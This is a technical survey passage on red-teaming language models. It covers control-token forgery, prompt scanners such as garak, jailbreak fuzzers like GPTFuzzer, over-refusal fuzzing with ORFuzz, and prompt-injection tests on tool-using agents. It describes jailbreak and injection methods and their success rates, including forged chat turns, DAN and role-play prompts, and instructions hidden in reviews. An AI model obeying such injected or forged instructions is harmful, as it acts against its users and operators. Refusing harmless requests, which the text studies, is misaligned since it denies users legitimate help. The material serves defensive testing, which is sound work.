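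The high figures mainly show that models can decode such text when told how. An attacker who controls only a web page or document can't normally put instructions in the system prompt, so the low figures are a better guide to the risk from such an attacker. But they come from simple trivia questions, and a newer model might investigate strange characters without a hint.

The tokeniser works correctly in these cases, because it passes on characters that are in the text. A filter could remove these characters first, but removing all of them would damage some emoji and text in several Indian scripts. Graves recommends removing only the patterns that hidden messages use.

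### Very long repetition

Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 bug report about ChatGPT repeating tokens endlessly as evidence that glitch tokens still affect GPT-6. A single user's report can't establish the cause. Liu and colleagues noted that an engine bug can also cause endless repetition, and a model can get stuck in a loop even when the engine works correctly.

A tester can narrow this down by running the same token numbers through a reference program, much as Ekka does. If the reply loops there too, the engine is probably not the cause. The tester can then replace a suspect token with normal pieces to see whether it is a glitch token. If the input is one word repeated thousands of times, a slow reply or an error may only mean that the request reached the server's length or memory limit.

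### Text that imitates control tokens

The markers that a chat template adds are control tokens, which the model learns to obey in training. They also have a written form, which anyone can look up for an open model. If a customer types that form into a message, the tokeniser should treat it as ordinary text.

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) checked 256 tokenisers from popular open chat models, and every one turned a control marker typed by a user into a real control token. The model then can't tell the user's marker from one that the server added. This failure is purely in the tokeniser, and it has an unusually good oracle because testers don't have to run the model or judge a reply. The test fails if a user's text produces a control token's number.

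The usual fix is a tokeniser setting that treats special tokens in messages as ordinary text, but 56.6% of the tokenisers remained vulnerable with it on. The setting covers only tokens that developers have registered as special, and many developers haven't registered the ones that mark tool calls and the model's reasoning. Yang and colleagues fuzzed the tokenisers with 16,415 variants of the markers, changing capitals, spacing and character forms. They found that 27.3% of the variants still produced a control token without a defence, and 5.1% did with the setting on.

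One solution is to process messages with a second copy of the tokeniser that cannot convert text into control tokens, while the server adds the real ones by number. This fully solves the problem of typed text producing control tokens. Deleting the markers from messages also blocks them, but it damages legitimate text, such as a question about how chat templates work.

Text that merely looks like a marker can still mislead the model. Yang and colleagues hid an instruction in text that five models were supposed to treat as data. The models followed it 62.5% of the time with no marker, 93.0% with a misspelt marker and 99.9% with a forged turn made of real control tokens. The researchers' fix reduced the last figure only to 92.8%. It helped much more when the system prompt also told the model to treat the user's message as data. With that warning, Llama-3.1-8B almost never followed the instruction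 when it had no marker, but followed it 98.3% of the time with the forged turn. Adding the fix reduced this to 50.0%.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, separated the two effects more directly by putting forged markers in a tool's output and comparing real control tokens with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. Using ordinary tokens lowered the attack's success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families. On Qwen3-8B the difference was only 8 points, because the model recognised the forged turn from its wording while reasoning. The difference grew to 50 points when reasoning was suppressed.

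Fixing the tokeniser can make a forged system message more effective. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models followed the forged message 46.9% of the time when it used real control tokens and 68.0% of the time after the fix. The fix leaves the forged text inside the user's turn, where these models were apparently more likely to follow it.

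## How do scanners test a model against known attack prompts?

A prompt scanner sends a system a collection of known attack prompts, usually several times each, and applies automatic rules to the replies to decide which attacks worked. The most influential scanner is garak, a free tool that others have copied or built on. A scan quickly shows whether published attacks work on a particular system, but it can't find attacks that aren't in the collection, and many of the prompts become less useful as models change.

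### How garak works

Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program that maps a network by sending packets to it and analysing the responses. NVIDIA now maintains garak. Version 0.18.0, the current version in early December 2026, has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. The probes cover a range of problems, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model should only process), leaked training data, malware and false claims.

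A typical run goes like this:

1. The harness, which manages the run, loads the chosen probes and the detectors that each probe names.
2. A probe puts each of its prompts into what garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* calls an attempt, a record that will also hold the replies.
3. If the user has switched on any buffs, they alter the prompt, for example by paraphrasing it, translating it or writing it in a code.
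4. The generator, which handles the connection to the target, sends the prompt and collects the replies, five by default.
5. The detectors look for the failure that the probe was trying to cause, and score each reply from 0 (no failure) to 1 (failure).
6. The evaluator turns these scores into pass and fail counts, and garak writes its reports.

Because these parts are separate, somebody with an unusual chatbot only has to write a new generator and can reuse all the existing probes. The target can be anything that accepts and returns text. Derczynski and colleagues point out that it need not contain a language model.

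Buffs resemble a fuzzer's mutations, but a buff makes the same kind of change whatever the replies are.

The default harness uses only the detectors that a probe's author chose. garak's *Managing it* describes an alternative that pairs each selected probe with every selected detector. This could catch unexpected failures, such as an insulting reply to a question about software, but many of the pairings make little sense.

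garak has grown a good deal since the 2024 paper, and now has probes for agents and for audio. It also asks for fewer replies. In December 2024, according to an older copy of NVIDIA's page, the default was ten per prompt. The change halves the cost of a scan but makes rare failures easier to miss. If a prompt works 5% of the time, the chance that every reply looks fine is about 60% with ten replies and 77% with five.

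### A harmless probe from prompt to verdict

One of garak's probes uses the EICAR string, 68 characters that antivirus programs deliberately flag. Antivirus researchers agreed on the string so that customers could check their software without handling a real virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. The test file contains no viral code and only prints a short message when run as a DOS program.

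The probe tries to get the target to output this string. Suppose garak sends one of the probe's prompts to the shop's chatbot and collects five replies. The detector searches each reply for the string and finds it in four. The evaluator records one pass out of five, which is an attack success rate of 80%. Garak then copies the four failures into a separate list of hits.

These hits show that nothing blocked the string between the model and the user. That matters only if the operator expected something to block it, so garak's documentation limits the probe to targets that are supposed to scan for viruses, and the probe is off by default. Repeating a harmless string on request is not a fault in a bare model. The hits also don't show that the model would write real malware, which is much harder and which training may have taught it to refuse.

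garak's detector records a hit when the EICAR test string is present in a chatbot's reply, but a working antivirus program could still let the reply through. EICAR's definition covers only files that begin with the string, contain nothing after it except blank characters, and are at most 128 characters long. Chatbots tend to write an introductory sentence first, which puts the reply outside that definition.

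A pass is just as ambiguous. The antivirus program may have blocked the reply, the model may have refused, or the model may have got one of the 68 characters wrong. A small model is quite likely to make such a mistake, because much of the string looks like random punctuation. To find out what happened, the tester has to read the replies in garak's full log, since the list of hits leaves out everything that passed.

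### Four kinds of detector

The EICAR detector is about as simple as a detector can be. Others have to judge replies that nobody could have predicted word for word:

| Detector | Suits | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | Output that the tester can specify exactly | Missing a failure in other words |
| Lookup | Facts that a database can settle | Relying on an outdated database |
| Trained classifier | General qualities, such as toxicity | Misreading text unlike its training examples |
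| Judge model | Whether a reply achieved a particular harmful goal | Misjudging the reply or the goal |

Searching a model's output for a fixed string works best when printing that string is itself the failure. One prompt injection probe tries to make the model print a particular sentence, so the detector only has to look for that sentence. Other probes hide text in a code, and the detector looks for the decoded text. These results also depend on how well the model can decode text. In NVIDIA's example, ChatGPT fails far more of the encoding tests than an older, weaker model, probably because the older model couldn't read most of the codes.

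Fixed strings are less reliable when they are only a sign of failure, not the failure itself. DAN ("do anything now") prompts tell the model to play a character without rules, and often to mark its replies with the character's name. A detector that looks only for this mark will pass a harmful answer that lacks it and fail a refusal that includes it. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* treats harmful replies without the expected mark as cases that the detector doesn't yet cover.

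garak uses lookups to check software packages. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. The detector finds the packages that a reply tries to use and compares them with a list of real ones. Derczynski and colleagues described a check for Python against the live package index. garak now uses stored lists for seven programming languages, and the default Python list dates from October 2024.

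An old list of real packages causes false alarms, because a newer model may recommend real packages released after the list was made. A fresh list can miss the most dangerous recommendations, because once an attacker registers a name that a model invented, the package exists and the detector passes it. garak has an optional cut-off date, which presumably lets testers ignore packages registered after a certain day, but it is not set by default.

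Refusals are harder to detect than packages. One of garak's detectors looks for phrases that ChatGPT once used to decline requests, and counts any reply without them as a successful attack. This works for a model that refuses in the same style, but the detector also counts a refusal in different wording, or even an empty reply, as a success. garak comes with a dummy target that always returns empty text, and NVIDIA's 2024 page warns that this target fails any test that requires the model to object.

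A newer detector uses a classifier trained on about 19,900 artificial examples of refusals and other replies. It should handle unfamiliar wording better, though it can still misclassify replies that don't resemble its training examples.

Checking whether the model refused is often the wrong test. A model may agree to explain something dangerous and then give only vague safety advice, or it may open with "I can't recommend this" and then give full instructions. A detector that looks for refusals is likely to misclassify both responses.

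Judge models can do better here. garak has one judge that checks whether the reply is a refusal and another that checks whether it contains harmful content that achieves the attacker's goal. The second judge counts a reply as safe if it is irrelevant or says "Sure" with nothing harmful after it. Derczynski and colleagues mentioned only keyword rules and classifiers as detectors in 2024, so judges are probably the most important addition since then. They are slower than the other detectors and also make mistakes. The default judge, Meta's Llama 3 70B, is a 2024 model that may not reliably assess a technical answer from a much stronger model, but users can choose a different judge.

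### From replies to scores

Derczynski and colleagues include extracts from a scan of GPT-3.5 Turbo that produced 11,426 hits. Users are unlikely to read all of them, so most depend on the summary.

The simplest summary is the attack success rate over all replies, but it doesn't show how the failures are distributed across prompts. For example, two models might each answer five attack prompts five times. The first complies with one prompt every time and always refuses the other four, while the second complies once with each prompt. Both have an attack success rate of 20%, but an attacker who can retry will get past the second model with any of the five prompts.

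garak's *Reporting* describes a measure called hit@k that separates these cases. It estimates the chance that at least one of *k* tries with the same prompt succeeds. If a prompt got *n* replies and *c* of them were hits, then

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With one hit in five replies, hit@2 is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. garak averages the result over all prompts. In the example, hit@1 is 20% for both models, but hit@5 is 20% for the first and 100% for the second.

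Counting a prompt as successful if any of its replies is flagged is closer to what an attacker cares about, but it also magnifies the detector's mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and the mistakes are independent, nearly 10% of prompts that get five harmless replies will have at least one flagged.

garak also compares each score with those of other models. For every pair of probe and detector, it takes the average pass rate of a set of recent models and works out how many standard deviations the target is above or below it. According to garak's *Calibration*, the set prefers models with public weights and includes no more than two from one provider.

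A model can score well relative to other models and still fail most of the time. If the others pass 10% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a model that passes 20% of the time is two standard deviations above average but still fails 80% of the time. garak therefore shows both the pass rate and the relative score, and converts each to a grade from 1 to 5. When it combines grades, it keeps the worst one so that averaging doesn't hide a serious failure.

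This conflicts somewhat with the original paper, in which Derczynski and colleagues call it pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because what counts as a failure depends on the application. Comparing models on a single probe avoids some of this problem, but an overall grade doesn't, because it depends on which probes the user ran.

### Why known prompts wear out

An attack prompt can stop working within weeks because companies keep changing the models they run, whereas a rule for a CVE stays valid for as long as anyone runs the vulnerable version.

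The garak scanner's *Writing a Probe* asks contributors to cite a source for each new probe, preferably an academic paper but otherwise a blog or social media post. Most of the attacks are therefore already public when they are added to the scanner. Model developers can read the same sources and train the model to refuse those prompts or add a filter that recognises them. Prompts published on the web may also end up in a later model's training data unintentionally.

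Derczynski and colleagues use the term dataset "rot" for what happens when scores go up over time but fewer and fewer of the prompts represent attacks that people currently use. They ran into this problem themselves when they trained a small model to write attacks, using a public collection of conversations in which people had tried to make a chatbot misbehave. They acknowledged that many developers had already used the same conversations to make their models safer.

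A high pass rate can mean that a model resists a type of attack or only that it recognises some well-known examples. Paraphrasing the prompts with a buff takes little effort and helps distinguish the two. If the original prompts fail but the paraphrases work, the model has probably learned the wording.

Old prompts that no longer work on any model also distort the average attack success rate. Suppose a scanner's 100 prompts succeed 20% of the time, and its next version adds 100 of these old prompts. The rate falls to 10% even though the model hasn't changed. Results from two versions of a scanner are comparable only if the tester runs the same prompts with the same detectors.

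Old prompts are still useful. Companies often run small or outdated models because they are cheap, and an attack that leading models have resisted for years may still work on those. A fixed list is also good for regression testing, which checks that a change to a system hasn't brought back an old problem. For new attacks, garak includes some probes that generate prompts and adapt them to the model's replies.

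### Other scanners

To keep its list of attacks current, Mozilla's security team 0DIN runs a bug bounty, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, and turns some of the reports into probes. In April 2026 it released a free scanner built on garak, with a graphical interface, scheduled scans and comparisons between models. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* lists 179 community probes and six from the bug bounty, and says the six techniques worked on real products before 0DIN reported them.

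Mozilla contrasts the scanner with benchmarks made of "textbook examples". This is a bit generous to the free version, since 0DIN's documentation states that the community probes come from garak's published list. The six others make up about 3% of the total. Mozilla does plan to add more as it discloses them, and the paid edition has nearly 500 probes that are not yet public. Secret prompts should stay useful for longer because developers can't train on them. The drawback is that outsiders can't check whether a secret prompt tests anything important. (0DIN also scores how harmful a reply is, instead of only counting hits.)

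With Giskard, an open-source testing library from a French company of the same name, the user describes the application in a few sentences and a language model writes tests to fit it. From a description of a shop's chatbot, it might write a question about another customer's parcel or a request for a refund that the shop's rules don't allow. No general list would contain these tests, and they may cover the failures the shop cares about most. But a poor description leads to poor tests. The tests can also differ from one run to the next, so two shops can't easily compare their scores. In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues, who make a competing tool, dismissed Giskard's as a small set of probes without a security focus, though that remark is now old.

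PyRIT, which Microsoft released in 2024, is more of a toolkit than a ready-made scanner. Its best-known feature is the multi-turn attack, in which one language model converses with the target to reach a goal the tester has set. The attacking model writes a message, reads the target's reply and writes another. After each turn, a scoring component checks whether the attack has reached the goal, and the conversation ends when it has or after a set number of turns.

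Testing with multi-turn conversations can expose weaknesses that single prompts miss, because each message may look harmless even if the conversation as a whole isn't. It costs more, though, and two runs rarely produce the same conversation, so a failure may be hard to reproduce unless the tester saves the whole exchange and replays it.

The designs have since become more alike. garak now also has some multi-turn probes, and for these it can judge only the final turn. Augustus, a newer scanner from the security company Praetorian, has the same five kinds of component as garak, under the same names, and reuses some of its probe names. NVIDIA describes its NeMo Auditor, still in early access, as "powered by garak".

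### Bare models and deployed applications

Testers can point most of these tools at a bare model or at a finished application. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* gives users a similar choice between a model alone and a model with guardrails, which filter its input and output. It's worth running both tests where possible. If an attack works on the bare model but fails on the application, a filter or the system prompt is stopping it, and the operator should be careful about changing either. If it works only on the application, the application has probably introduced the weakness. Some attacks make sense only against an application. For example, a bare model can't leak the application's private instructions because it has never received them.

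garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes an attempt, still experimental and incomplete in July 2026, to allow for the different rules of different applications. It separates an attack's technique, such as asking the model to play somebody's grandmother, from its intent, such as obtaining product keys for software. garak can then try one technique with many intents and show in a table which combinations worked.

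The same approach includes asking for the behaviour without any attack. If the shop's chatbot gives product keys to anyone who asks, the grandmother story didn't cause the leak. A scanner without this baseline would report a successful jailbreak, and the developers might spend a week blocking role-play when the model had no rule against giving out keys.

Connecting a scanner to a real application can be difficult. *LLMHaxor Update* (Walton, 2026) describes professional security tests in which the tester has to log in, keep the session alive and notice when an access token expires. Many chatbots now send their replies in pieces over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions, and Walton had to write an adapter before his tool could test them. Some clients also require testers to use a company machine without internet access, where installing a large scanner may be impossible.

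These problems can produce wrong results without a visible error. Suppose the session expires halfway through a scan and the chatbot's server answers every later prompt with a login page. The page doesn't contain the EICAR string, so the detector for that string records passes. It doesn't contain a refusal either, so the keyword detector for refusals records successful attacks. garak counts replies it can't score separately, but it may not include the login page in that count because the page is ordinary text.

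If the application keeps the conversation history between prompts, an early attack may make the model more likely to refuse or comply with later ones. Starting a new session for every attempt avoids this but can trigger the gateway's request limit.

Walton warns that if a message is badly formatted, the tester may be "not really testing the layer you thought you were". Testers can check for this by asking an ordinary question with a known answer, such as the shop's opening hours, at the start of the scan and every few minutes afterwards. If the correct answer stops coming back, the results since the last correct answer are unreliable.

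## How do fuzzers search for failing prompts that nobody has listed?

A prompt fuzzer mutates seed prompts by rewriting them, sends the results to a model and keeps the rewrites that work as seeds for the next round. The oracle, which decides whether a rewrite worked, is usually a judge model. These fuzzers find failing prompts that aren't on any scanner's list, though many closely resemble known attacks. It's harder to tell how much guiding the search helps, because a fuzzer makes thousands of attempts and some would succeed without guidance.

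### GPTFuzzer

Later work still borrows heavily from the fuzzer that Yu, Lin and colleagues presented in *GPTFUZZER* (2023). It searches for jailbreak templates, which are texts with a gap for a forbidden question. One round goes like this:

1. The fuzzer picks a template from a pool, which starts with 77 that people had written by hand.
2. ChatGPT rewrites it in one of five ways: it writes a new template in the same style, merges two templates, adds text at the beginning, shortens the template or rephrases it.
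3. The fuzzer puts each of 100 forbidden questions into the new template and sends them to the target model.
4. A judge model decides which replies contain forbidden content.
5. If at least one does, the new template joins the pool.

The judge has to be fast because it must classify every reply. Yu and colleagues trained a small classifier on replies they had labelled by hand. It matched their labels on 96% of 1,540 new replies and took 37 seconds to process them all. GPT-4 matched their labels on 92% and took nearly an hour and a half.

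Templates differ a lot in quality, so the fuzzer needs a rule for choosing the next one to rewrite. A common rule in fuzzing gives each seed a score:

score = r̄ + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the seed's average success so far, n is how often the fuzzer has chosen it, N is the total number of rounds, and c is a constant that determines how strongly the rule favours rarely chosen seeds. Suppose c is 0.5 and the fuzzer has run 100 rounds. A seed chosen 19 times with an average success of 0.30 scores 0.30 + 0.34 = 0.64. A seed chosen once with an average success of 0.10 scores 0.10 + 1.07 = 1.17, so the fuzzer tries that one next.

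This rule can still get stuck on one successful template and its descendants. GPTFuzzer therefore arranges the templates in a family tree, starts at the top, and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score. At each step, it has some chance of stopping early and using the template it has reached. It also gives smaller rewards to templates deeper in the tree.

The main target was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which resisted most of the human-written templates. The best human-written template worked on 20% of the 100 questions, and the best five together worked on 47%. After 50,000 queries, enough to test 500 new templates, GPTFuzzer's best template worked on 60% and its best five together on 87%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the fuzzer searched using the same 100 questions. In a separate test with new questions, GPTFuzzer's best five templates worked more than 60% of the time on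 GPT-4 and over 90% on Claude 2, both now very old models.

GPTFuzzer's results depended heavily on its starting seeds. For 46 of the questions, every human-written template had failed. GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 46, with an average of 22 queries, when it started from the five strongest templates. It succeeded on only 21, even with up to 500 queries for each, when it started from templates that had failed on every question. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the new templates often share expressions and structure with the old ones, so the method mainly finds variants of known attacks.

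### Learning from near misses

GPTFuzzer's judge gives a yes or no for each reply, so the fuzzer can't distinguish a rewrite that almost worked from one that failed completely. If the target refuses everything, the pool never grows. Many of its successors add a graded signal. A fuzzer by He and colleagues, which rewrites social media posts, could use the classifier's confidence, and always chose the post with the lowest confidence to rewrite next. A chatbot normally gives no such number when it refuses a request.

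*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents TriageFuzz, a fuzzer that uses a second, open model to estimate whether the target will refuse a prompt. It runs each prompt through the open model and reads the internal numbers from one of its middle layers. A simple classifier, trained on prompts that models tend to refuse and on harmless ones, turns these numbers into a refusal score between 0 and 1. The fuzzer also works out from the open model which words contribute most to refusal, and rewrites only those parts. It then uses more of its remaining queries on the rewrites that seem closest to being accepted.

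This works only if the target refuses roughly the same things as the open model. Chen and colleagues found that different models' refusal scores ranked prompts very similarly, with correlations often close to 0.9. But the prompts included both harmful and harmless ones, which makes a high correlation easier to get. If the two groups were the same size, models that could tell them apart but ranked prompts at random within each group would still have a correlation of 0.75.

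TriageFuzz needed over 70% fewer queries than earlier methods to reach a 90% success rate. With 25 queries per request, it succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4o and 94% of those to GPT-3.5. Both models are several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to its performance on today's leading models. The query count also excludes the work done on the open model. That is reasonable for an attacker, whose account may be suspended after repeated attempts, but using fewer queries matters less to a company testing its own model.

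Other successors change what the fuzzer mutates. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) searches for combinations of conversational strategies. It tries each combination over several turns and uses the judge's highest severity score as feedback. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) mutates the chat template rather than the request. Users of a hosted chatbot can't normally change the chat template, but somebody running an open model can, and so could callers of the older vLLM versions that accepted a template with each request.

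### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model can also fail by refusing harmless requests. If somebody asks how to kill a Python process and the model refuses because of the word "kill", a prompt scanner would probably count the refusal as a pass. *ORFUZZ* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuzzer built to find such over-refusals.

Twenty volunteers first judged 2,500 pairs of prompts and replies. The prompts in OR-Bench, an existing test of over-refusal, are meant to be harmless, but the volunteers considered about half of those sampled to be harmful. A model that refuses those prompts may be behaving correctly, so the fuzzer needed an oracle that checks the prompt as well as the reply.

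ORFuzz, the fuzzer they built, has the following parts:

- **Seeds.** It starts with more than 300 prompts per model from existing collections, sorts them into eight topics such as privacy and cybersecurity, and uses a tree search much like GPTFuzzer's, with the topics as the main branches.
- **Mutations.** Some are general rewrites. Others add alarming words without making the request harmful, or move the request to a different setting. The language model DeepSeek-R1 does the rewriting, and revises its own instructions based on which versions worked best.
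- **Oracle.** Two judge models, trained on the volunteers' answers, estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful and the probability that the model answered it. The target model is asked whether its refusal was about safety.

The reward is (refusal − harm + 1)/2, where "refusal" is the probability that the model refused for safety reasons and "harm" is the probability that the prompt is harmful. A prompt with a refusal score of 0.8 and a harm score of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.8. If the harm score were 0.8, the reward would fall to 0.5, because the refusal would probably be justified.

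Zhang and colleagues generated 450 prompts for each of five small open models. They also tested versions of ORFuzz with parts removed, and three other methods:

| Method | Over-refusals | Average similarity | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORFuzz | 6.98% | 0.308 | 8 |
| ORFuzz, random mutations | 5.11% | 0.355 | 8 |
| ORFuzz, random seeds | 4.36% | 0.313 | 8 |
| ORFuzz, fixed instructions | 3.16% | 0.271 | 8 |
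| OR-Bench's rewriting method | 1.91% | 0.263 | 6 |
| GPTFuzzer, adapted | 0.58% | 0.353 | 5 |
| Asking DeepSeek-R1 directly | 0.40% | 0.708 | 3 |

The average combines very different results across models. ORFuzz found over-refusals with 16% of its prompts on Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.33% (six prompts) on Phi-3.5-mini. The same judges guided the search and counted the successes, so some of those successes may be judging errors.

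Zhang and colleagues also published a benchmark of 1,855 of these prompts. Ten models refused them 63.56% of the time on average. That rate isn't comparable with the 6.98%, because the benchmark includes only prompts that had already caused over-refusals in at least three of the original five models, and those five are among the ten.

### Substitutes for code coverage

Code coverage barely distinguishes one prompt from another, so researchers have tried several substitutes. The simplest are the variety of the texts and the range of topics, but neither tracks ORFuzz's success very well. The version with fixed instructions had more varied results than the full fuzzer, measured by average similarity in meaning, but found fewer than half as many over-refusals. All four versions covered all eight topics, so topic coverage couldn't distinguish the best from the worst. It may still help reveal gaps,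 such as when a fuzzer finds failures only in questions about hacking.

Another approach is to measure neuron coverage, which counts how many of a model's neurons, its basic calculating units, have produced an output above some threshold at least once. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of this measure on older language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2. One problem was that, with a low threshold, ordinary test sentences activated every neuron in BERT almost immediately, which left no new coverage for a fuzzer to find.

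They also compared altered sentences that the model now misclassified with ones it still classified correctly. Adding the misclassified sentences raised coverage by only about 0.32% more than adding the others. Neuron coverage therefore rises mostly because the text is new, whether or not it causes an error.

Coverage guidance improved a fuzzer slightly. Of 10,000 randomly altered inputs, 15.89% caused a wrong classification. The simplest coverage measure raised this to 16.04%, and three measures together to 20.45%. However, the random method changed only the original sentences, while the guided one could alter the same sentence repeatedly. More changes make an error more likely, which may explain some of the gain. A better control would also let the random method build on its earlier changes.

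Calculating the three measures that guide the search also took about 265 seconds. At its own success rate, the random method would need about 2,870 more inputs to find as many errors, so it would catch up if it could test 11 inputs a second in those 265 seconds. A graphics processor can probably do that easily with models this small.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most neurons have nothing to do with safety and only add noise. When they added harmless prompts to one test set, ordinary neuron coverage rose by 21.6% on average, compared with only 9.6% when they added successful jailbreaks. A fuzzer guided by this coverage would favor the harmless prompts.

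Their alternative runs 100 harmful prompts through the model, finds the 64 directions along which the model's internal numbers vary most, and measures coverage only along those directions. Harmless prompts raised this coverage by 0.8% and jailbreaks by 7.7%.

Wei and colleagues also used both kinds of coverage to choose prompts from a pool in which half were harmless or repetitive. When they had selected half the pool, about 75% of the prompts chosen with their best measure were useful, compared with 25% for neuron coverage. Random selection would have given about 50%.

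The safety-related measure looks the most promising of these substitutes, but evidence that it predicts new failures is limited. Wei and colleagues used it to rank existing prompts, not to guide a fuzzer towards new ones. A fuzzer that tries to maximise the measure might produce strange text that scores highly without causing a harmful reply. The measure also requires access to the model's internals, and the largest model Wei and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters.

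### Fuzzing for hallucinations

A hallucination is a fluent answer that the evidence doesn't support. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) look for hallucinations in models that answer questions about images. They start from 2,170 seeds, each an image paired with a question, and 900 of the questions have a yes-or-no answer. The questions test whether the model invents objects, follows misleading instructions or makes up facts.

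The mutations should leave the correct answer unchanged. Text mutations add irrelevant background, add many extra conditions or attribute a false statement to an authority. Image mutations add distracting objects, lower-quality copies or additional pictures. The fuzzer uses a fifth of the seeds to learn which changes work best, either with a simple search rule or with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Zhou and colleagues found that both methods worked but that reinforcement learning uncovered hallucinations more efficiently.

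The oracle can be stricter than a general judge because each seed comes with known right answers and often known wrong ones. The simplest measure counts a reply as a hallucination if it matches a listed wrong answer. As written in the paper, the rule also counts a reply as correct if it matches neither list, so it would miss a newly invented wrong answer. This may be a misprint, because the rule also checks for right answers, and that check would then be pointless. Other measures split the reply into individual claims and check them with object detectors, rules and language models.

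Hallucinations were common even without fuzzing, at rates of 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32.7% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.1. Zhou and colleagues report that performance declined significantly further under fuzzing. But fuzzing also made the average prompt about 17 times as long, so some of the extra errors may come from the added length alone. Padding the same questions with neutral text of equal length would help separate the effect of length from the effect of what the fuzzer added.

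### Guidance and the number of attempts

A fuzzer can get past some refusals by trying many random changes to a prompt, without any guidance. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly altered each of 159 harmful requests in 5,000 ways, changing only the surface of the text. Of the 795,000 resulting prompts, 26,946 (3.4%) got past Llama-3-8B's refusals. If every attempt had the same 3.4% chance of success, 25 random variants per request would be enough to succeed at least once with 58% of the requests. The true figure is probably lower, because some requests are much easier than others.

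Some of these successes may not need the changes to the prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) links inconsistent refusals to the random seed and temperature used in sampling. Some models also comply with many harmful requests as written. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) found that unchanged requests succeeded 8% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 56% on GLM-4-9B, so a fuzzer with a 60% success rate on GLM-4-9B would have added only about four percentage points.

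A fair test of guidance would give the same number of queries to four methods: repeating the unchanged request, altering it at random, having a language model rewrite it without feedback, and running the full fuzzer. Published comparisons often don't do this. Yu and colleagues found that rewriting the best human template without feedback hardly improved it, and concluded that feedback was important. But they made only five such rewrites, while GPTFuzzer used 80,000 queries to find its templates.

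Their test of seed selection is fairer, because each version had the same 50,000 queries. When GPTFuzzer chose its seeds at random, its best template worked on 37% of the questions, compared with 60% for the full version. ORFuzz with random seeds found over-refusals at a rate of 4.36%, compared with 6.98%. In both cases, the random version scored about 62% as high as the guided one.

These comparisons probably understate the value of guidance in one respect, because even GPTFuzzer's random version kept only the templates that had worked. They are also noisy. When GPTFuzzer took its templates in turn, the best one worked on 29% of the questions, 8 percentage points below random choice, though neither method favours good seeds. Yu and colleagues give only one figure for each method, so it's hard to know how much the results would vary between runs.

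Guidance seems to matter most when queries are scarce. With 25 queries per request, TriageFuzz beat earlier methods by 20 to 40 percentage points. A company testing its own model can make far more attempts. It could reasonably start with repeated and randomly altered prompts, then use a guided fuzzer on the requests the model still refuses.

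## What changes when the model can call tools?

A model that can call tools can cause harm through its actions as well as its text. An attacker puts text where the model will read it, such as in a chat message, a web page or a product review. The model writes a tool call influenced by that text, and ordinary code executes the call. Testing gets easier in one respect, because a tester can check whether a file changed or a forbidden function ran, without judging whether a reply was harmful.

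Developers usually call a system that works this way an agent. Many agents reach their tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to external tools. An MCP server gives each tool a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The model reads the descriptions to choose a tool, so they are another input that an attacker might control.

### A test with a marker file

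Suppose an agent can read a shop's customer reviews and save files in a folder. A tester sets up an isolated copy of the system with an empty folder and adds a sentence to one review asking for an empty file named marker.txt. The tester then asks the agent to summarise the reviews, which doesn't require creating a file. When the agent finishes, a script checks the folder for marker.txt. If the file is there, the agent followed an instruction in a review, even though reviewers should have no control over it.

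The script ignores the agent's reply because the agent may claim to have made the file without calling the tool, or make the file without mentioning it.

The test needs two controls. The tester should run it without the added sentence, in case something else creates the file, and should also ask the model directly to create the file, in case the tool is broken. Each run needs a clean folder, and the tester should repeat each one several times because the model's choices vary.

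A marker can also reveal a flaw in the tool itself. If the tool is supposed to write only inside its own folder, but some file name makes the marker appear elsewhere on the disk, the tool isn't checking file names properly.

### Sending bad calls to a tool server

The most direct test sends calls straight to the tool server, without the model. A fuzzer reads a tool's schema and sends calls that violate it, for example by omitting a required field, putting a word where a number belongs or adding an unknown field. The server should reject each call with an error and keep running. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists seven reported issues in which mismatched data structures or formats between tools and servers caused parsing failures and validation errors. This kind of fuzzing should be good at finding such mismatches.

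Calls that obey the schema matter at least as much as calls that violate it. A schema may require only that a file path be text, so a malicious path can pass. A fuzzer therefore also needs valid calls with malicious contents and a way to check what those calls did.

AI-Infra-Guard, the Tencent scanner that matches software versions to known flaws, also tests live MCP servers. It lists the tools, has a language model write several test inputs for each kind of threat, and calls the tools with them. Yang and colleagues give it the rule "analyze the result, not the input". Because the scanner wrote the attack itself, it should flag a tool that returns the contents of a database, but not one that merely repeats the attack back.

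*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports full tests of 414 of 640 live MCP servers, which led to 68 registered security advisories. An earlier study covered 7,973 servers but checked only whether they required a login, without calling any tools.

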